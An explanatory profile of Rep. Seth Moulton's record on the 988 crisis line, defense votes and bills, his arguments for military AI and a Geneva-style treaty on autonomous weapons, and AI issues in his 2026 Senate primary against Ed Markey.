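Moulton played a smaller part in creating 988, the national number for people in a mental health crisis, than he sometimes suggests. He was an original cosponsor of a 2019 House bill to create it, whose lead sponsor was Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican. The version that became law in October 2020 was a Senate bill by Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican. In the June 2026 Senate debate, Moulton said he had passed the legislation that created 988, and McCullough and colleagues judged the claim accurate because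 he had co-authored the House bill.

The Federal Communications Commission had also ordered phone companies that July to connect 988 calls to the existing suicide hotline by 2022. The law made the number permanent and let states charge phone customers a fee to pay for the service. Moulton deserves some of the credit, especially for campaigning on the idea when he ran for president, but he shares it with several people in both parties. The line has handled more than 13 million calls, texts and chats since it opened in 2022.

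### Votes on Iran and the defense budget

The Senate race drew more attention to Moulton's votes on defense. In their final debate, on August 20, 2026, Markey criticized him over two votes from the previous year. One came in June 2025, after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, when Moulton and most other House Democrats voted to set aside a resolution to impeach Trump. That December, Moulton voted the other way on a new impeachment measure, again with most of his party.

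Markey also said Moulton had voted for a "trillion-dollar defense budget", referring to the December 2025 NDAA. Moulton said he supported the bill because it included important oversight and policy guardrails. Sherman, Henry-Seymore and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-checking Ed Markey and Seth Moulton’s final debate in Massachusetts Democratic primary*, called the charge cherry-picked because the NDAA does not itself fund anything. Moulton voted against the bills that did provide defense money when they came before the House in July 2025 and in January and February 2026.

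Moulton and Markey both opposed the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. In June, Moulton voted against the next NDAA. He told Markey that he had "voted against the defense bill after the war in Iran started". The war is a sufficient reason for the change, but a Democratic primary less than three months away may also have influenced his vote.

### Did he pass a major bill?

John Deaton, the Republican who later lost to Markey, said in a June debate with Moulton that after nearly 12 years in office Moulton "can't name one major bill on housing, healthcare, or energy" that had improved the lives of working families. Deaton said he was excluding the 988 law.

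Asked what he had achieved, Moulton cited the Brandon Act and two bills that have not passed. Those bills were the Afghan Adjustment Act and a plan to authorize up to $41 billion a year for five years to build high-speed rail, an interest from his job in Texas. This was a weak answer, and he could have given a better one.

His campaign later pointed to a law that let people with ALS, a fatal disease that gradually paralyzes the body, receive federal disability insurance without a five-month wait. The wait was a serious problem because many patients live only a few years after diagnosis. Moulton and Peter King, a New York Republican, introduced the House bill, and Trump signed the Senate's version in December 2020.

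Moulton was also the lead sponsor of two smaller laws. A 2016 law set up a trial that let veterans book their own medical appointments online, and a 2017 law dealt with reimbursing federal employees for using services such as Uber on work trips.

Deaton was therefore right about housing and energy, since Moulton has written no major law on either. On health care, the charge is true only if "working families" excludes service members and people with ALS. None of his laws changed the health system as a whole, but few House members write one that does, and Congress passes only a small share of the bills they introduce.

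Deaton also mocked Moulton for blaming Republicans. That excuse has some merit, since Republicans controlled the House for eight of his twelve years, and the Brandon Act, the ALS law and the 988 law all passed in the four years when Democrats controlled it. But a Republican Senate passed two of the three first, and Trump signed them.

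## His case for military AI and for rules to govern it

Moulton's early remarks about AI concerned automation and jobs. While running for president in 2019, he also treated AI as a matter of national power, warning that breaking up the largest American technology companies would help China. The Future of Defense Task Force then recommended both winning the AI race and negotiating a global treaty. He has argued for both ever since.

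In November 2022 Moulton spoke at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He complained that the Pentagon was slow to adopt AI and that the government was doing "next to nothing" about international rules for it, according to DefenseScoop's *HASC lawmaker Seth Moulton urges faster adoption*. In May 2023 he wrote in The Boston Globe that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and he gave several interviews on the subject that year.

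### The argument

Moulton argues that the side with better AI will have the advantage in war. At Hudson he cited the AlphaDogfight Trials, air combat simulations run by DARPA, in which AI systems beat human pilots. He added that computers already do about 90% of the flying on commercial flights, though he was plainly guessing at the number. The comparison is loose, because an airliner's autopilot doesn't have to fight an enemy. He gave Fox News examples closer to his own experience as a platoon commander, saying that robots could do dangerous jobs that now fall to young Marines and that software could get useful data to platoons spread across Pacific islands.

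He thinks the United States is adopting military AI too slowly. At Hudson he wanted every new weapons system to include AI or be able to work with it, and said lawmakers were looking for ways to "force" the Pentagon to comply. But six months later, when a House bill to speed up the Pentagon's use and governance of AI was in draft, he told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that top-down Pentagon regulation might slow adoption further. He had been privately urging the heads of the armed services to go ahead on their own. His model was Force Design 2030, the Marine Corps' plan for countering China in the Pacific, which the Corps had drawn up without waiting for the secretary of defense.

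Moulton admitted that competition between the services might waste money and duplicate work. It could also make his other goal harder to reach, since each service would decide for itself how far to trust the software.

Moulton also claims that China and Russia care less than the United States about killing civilians. Without common rules, he argues, the United States will build more limits into its weapons than China or Russia will, and their weapons will probably be more lethal as a result. He asked GBH's listeners to imagine Vladimir Putin with a robot that limits civilian casualties until somebody turns off a switch, and then kills everything in its path.

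This assumes restraint makes a weapon less effective. Sometimes it does, but a weapon that better distinguishes soldiers from civilians may also be better at hitting soldiers. Moulton believes AI on the battlefield could reduce civilian casualties, according to Fox News Radio's *The High-Stakes Race To Militarize Artificial Intelligence*. If so, the United States might give up less by being careful than he fears.

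He concludes that the United States should write the rules now, "before everybody's AI gets a lot better", and calls this a matter of national security as well as ethics. He does not want a pause in AI development. In 2023 he preferred to focus on the most dangerous uses, naming warfare and disinformation, rather than have Congress regulate the whole industry, which he said sounded "hopeless".

Moulton proposed two principles for AI in warfare. A human should make every decision to kill, and nobody should program an AI system to ignore the established laws of war. He told The Cipher Brief that there were probably more, and that experts around the world should debate them.

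### The Geneva Conventions as a model

Moulton usually describes the agreement he wants as Geneva Conventions for AI. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect wounded and sick soldiers on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians in enemy hands. Every country has joined them. Governments must teach the rules to their troops and prosecute people who commit the worst violations.

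The conventions mostly govern how armies treat people in their power and do not ban particular weapons. The detailed rules on attacks, such as the duty to avoid excessive harm to civilians, come mainly from a 1977 addition that the United States has signed but never ratified. Moulton's second principle fits this model well, since it would apply existing law to a new kind of machine. His first would limit the machine itself, which countries have normally done through separate treaties.

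Some of those treaties are discouraging precedents. The United States, China and Russia have all stayed out of the strict bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Moulton's own example, the ban on blinding lasers, is more promising. All three countries accepted it in the 1990s or later, and he pointed out that armies do not use the lasers even though they are fairly easy to make. But he expects AI to be central to every country's war plans, which blinding lasers never were.

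He also cites nuclear arms control, which he says the world took up shortly after the United States developed the bomb. But in 1946, when no other country had the bomb, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature only in 1968, after five countries had tested them. The American lead was not enough to secure an agreement, because the Soviet Union preferred to catch up first. Moulton has allowed for a similar delay, telling The Cipher Brief that it might take a terrible disaster before people took the warnings seriously.

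### Would other countries cheat?

China and Russia might sign a treaty and ignore it if they are as indifferent to civilian deaths as Moulton says. He accepts that countries will cheat to some extent, but he told Fox News that the Geneva Conventions have "helped a lot" despite violations, and that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good.

That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a treaty is worthless unless everyone obeys it, but it does not address how hard violations are to detect. Inspectors can count missiles, and the Red Cross can visit prisoners, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and an army can change the software after an inspection. A treaty would have to control the switch on Putin's imaginary robot, which an inspector might never find.

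A treaty could still do some good without full inspection. Governments might agree to keep humans in charge of certain decisions because they fear accidents or losing control of their own forces. China has been willing to join weaker statements. It was among 57 governments that backed a call for responsible military use of AI at a summit in the Netherlands in February 2023, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey published for the American Society of International Law. The call had no legal force, and the organizers had not invited Russia.

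### Had the Pentagon done "almost nothing"?

In the GBH interview, Moulton said the Pentagon had done "almost nothing" since the Task Force's report. He had just mentioned both parts of his program, developing AI faster and setting international standards for it. His claim is more accurate about development than about standards.

Moulton told Fox News that the Pentagon's AI programs were still "piecemeal". This fits the scorecard he and Jim Banks had published in 2022, in which the proposals on AI in weapons programs were among those that had made the least progress.

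On rules, the government had done a good deal by then:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability |
| May 2021 | A Pentagon memorandum set out how to put the principles into practice |
| June 2022 | The Pentagon published a more detailed strategy for doing so |
| January 2023 | The Pentagon updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons |
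| February 2023 | The State Department proposed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI |
| May 2023 | The United States and six other countries proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons at the United Nations |

The principles predated the Task Force's report, so Moulton could reasonably omit them, and the State Department produced the declaration. But the Pentagon had taken three steps of its own since the report, so "almost nothing" was an exaggeration.

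The nonbinding declaration listed twelve sets of good practices, such as rigorous testing. An official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The declaration had no announced supporters as late as October 2023. Dozens of countries endorsed it starting that November, but China and Russia did not.

None of this was the binding treaty Moulton wanted, and he was right that the government had made no progress toward one. The United States opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, rather than neglecting the issue, though a clear majority of countries in the UN talks favored one. The talks worked by consensus, which kept their results modest for years, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty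 by 2026. In making his case publicly, Moulton focused mostly on Chinese and Russian behavior and said little about his own government's resistance.

He also made American policy sound closer to his first principle than it was. Fox News reported that Pentagon officials had no interest in AI that makes military decisions on its own, and Moulton said he trusted that this was America's position. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a commander can judge that conditions are suitable and send out a weapon that then finds and attacks targets by itself.

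Moulton's favorite example, the Patriot missile defense system, blurs the same distinction. He told GBH that it was a mainly autonomous weapon because it finds its targets but a person still has to push the button. Under the directive's definitions, a system that works that way is only semiautonomous. His principle is harder to apply to weapons that fire without a person triggering them.

### Military AI in 2026

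In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, fought publicly over who should decide to kill. The Pentagon had given Anthropic and three other companies contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. It later asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical to national defense, but objected that current models were not reliable enough to run them.

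On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then moved to bar defense contractors from working with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. A federal district court in California ruled for the company in August, finding unlawful retaliation against protected speech, according to *supply chain risk* (Gellis and Masnick, 2026) on the technology blog Techdirt. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting, the Federal Times reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

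Moulton does not appear to have taken a prominent public position on the dispute, although it concerned the first of his two principles. Sen. Ed Markey, his opponent in the Senate race, did so in a letter to Hegseth dated the day of Trump's order, which called the threats against Anthropic "a chilling abuse of government power" (Office of Sen. Ed Markey, 2026).

Congress took up military AI that summer in the NDAA for fiscal 2027. The House Armed Services Committee's version would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to software that helps plan operations or recommends targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, called this a "big change" and said the military had used a lot of such software to plan strikes on Iran. The bill would also set up a program for reporting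 AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk. Both proposals came from the subcommittee on cyber and innovative technologies, not from Moulton's.

He was one of 12 members, all Democrats, who voted against the bill in committee. The five provisions his office highlighted concerned the cost of the Iran war, an engine program, funding for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the name of an Army base, and reports on readiness in the Pacific, and none was about AI. His reasons for voting no included an old theme from the Task Force. He said the budget claimed to pay for new technology while refusing to give up the old, which he called "fiscally indefensible and strategically stupid" (Office of Rep. Seth Moulton, *Moulton Votes No on NDAA Passage in House Armed Services Committee*, 2026).

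The Senate Armed Services Committee went further, approving rules that would write the directive's requirement of human judgment into law and spell out some of what it means. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and the systems would have to record how they chose targets. The text came largely from a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, two senior Democrats, and also drew on one by Mark Kelly, whom Serve America had backed in 2020. The committee's text also encouraged the military to use autonomous weapons as widely as possible, combining faster adoption with limits much as Moulton had proposed.

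The same text would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Markey had sought such a ban in 2023 with three House members, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Moulton was not one of the three, though he was by then the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that handles nuclear weapons.

In July 2026 Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced H.R. 9729, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. It would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility" when the military uses autonomous weapons or other systems with AI. Representatives Barrett, Jacobs and Foushee joined him as original sponsors, but Moulton did not. His absence is weak evidence about his view of the bill, because members can add their names later and he was in the middle of a Senate campaign. But along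 with the NDAA list, it suggests that he was not leading the House's work on the subject in 2026.

### AI in the Senate race

During the campaign Moulton talked more about domestic AI policy. In July 2026 he told local reporters that he supported "state by state regulation", with federal rules in the long run, according to Cambridge Day (2026). He wanted states and towns to experiment with ways of holding technology companies accountable. This was broader than his position in 2023, when he wanted the government to concentrate on the worst cases.

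Moulton's opponent, Markey, held a similar position. He and Warren had urged other Democrats to oppose any NDAA that blocked state AI laws. Moulton stressed their difference in age, telling the reporters that people do not look at 80-year-old senators and think "they're going to figure out AI".

In the last debate between Moulton and Markey, on August 20, Boston Globe columnist Adrian Walker asked them how they used AI. Markey said he used "whatever comes up" on his devices and did not know which companies made it. Moulton said he was careful about how he used AI and that the country needed new leaders to regulate it. He called Markey's grasp of the technology "potentially disqualifying" (Willingham, 2026, *This baby boomer vs. Gen X Senate race emerges as key test*).

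Markey replied that what mattered was putting safeguards around the technology, not "whether it's called Siri or it's called Claude". He had proposed such safeguards in Congress. His Youth AI Privacy Act, which had passed a Senate committee two weeks earlier, would make chatbots tell minors that they are not human and would limit addictive features. His No Robot Bosses Act would stop employers from relying mainly on automated systems to hire, fire or promote people. In a pro-Markey article in The Nation, *The Fight for Serious AI Regulation Just Won a Big Victory*, Nichols (2026) presented this record as the real answer to Moulton's attack.

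Markey overstated part of his record when he said a children's privacy law he wrote in 1998 lets families sue companies such as Google when their children come to harm. Sherman and colleagues pointed out that only federal regulators and state attorneys general can sue under it. Moulton blamed Markey for the 1996 telecommunications law, part of which shields social media companies from liability for what their users post.

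Some young voters shared Moulton's concern. Matt Kelly, who led the College Democrats at UMass Lowell and supported Markey, admitted to Willingham that the senator's response "wasn't a good answer". But Kelly cared more about Markey's plans to regulate data centers, as a developer wanted to build one in Lowell. A senator can write a sound law about chatbots without using one, but Moulton's argument depended on voters doubting that. Markey won by almost 30 points twelve days after the debate.

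Money from the AI industry also entered the race in support of Markey. The largest donor to Commonwealth Together, a super PAC supporting him, was Public First Action, a nonprofit financed by Anthropic (Shaw, 2026, *Private Equity Execs Bankroll Super PAC Backing Moulton vs. Markey*). Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Public First Action campaigns for AI safety and had received $20 million from Anthropic earlier in the year (Axios, 2026, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*).

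The next two largest donors to Commonwealth Together gave $450,000 each, so Public First Action must have given at least that much. The super PAC had raised about $2.7 million by August 12, according to Commonwealth Together PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), so the nonprofit gave a sixth or more of the total. Markey had defended Anthropic against the Pentagon in February, but he had been pressing for limits on AI for years before that, so the donation more likely followed his views than shaped them. Even with the donation, Commonwealth Together spent $2.2 million, while Advance Progress, the super PAC backing Moulton, spent at least $5.4 million. Advance Progress got more than 40% of its money from people in private equity and venture capital.

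Moulton had a financial interest in AI through his investment in webAI, a company that works with the Army. When Markey raised his defense holdings in the August 3 debate, Moulton said they were really his wife's investments and called the criticism "sexist". But the webAI stake was in Moulton's own retirement account, as Kuttner (2026) reported in The American Prospect, a liberal magazine. Moulton had been urging the military to buy more AI since at least 2020, and there is no public evidence that the investment influenced him. Still, he stood to gain if the Pentagon took his advice, and his answer in the debate did not address that.
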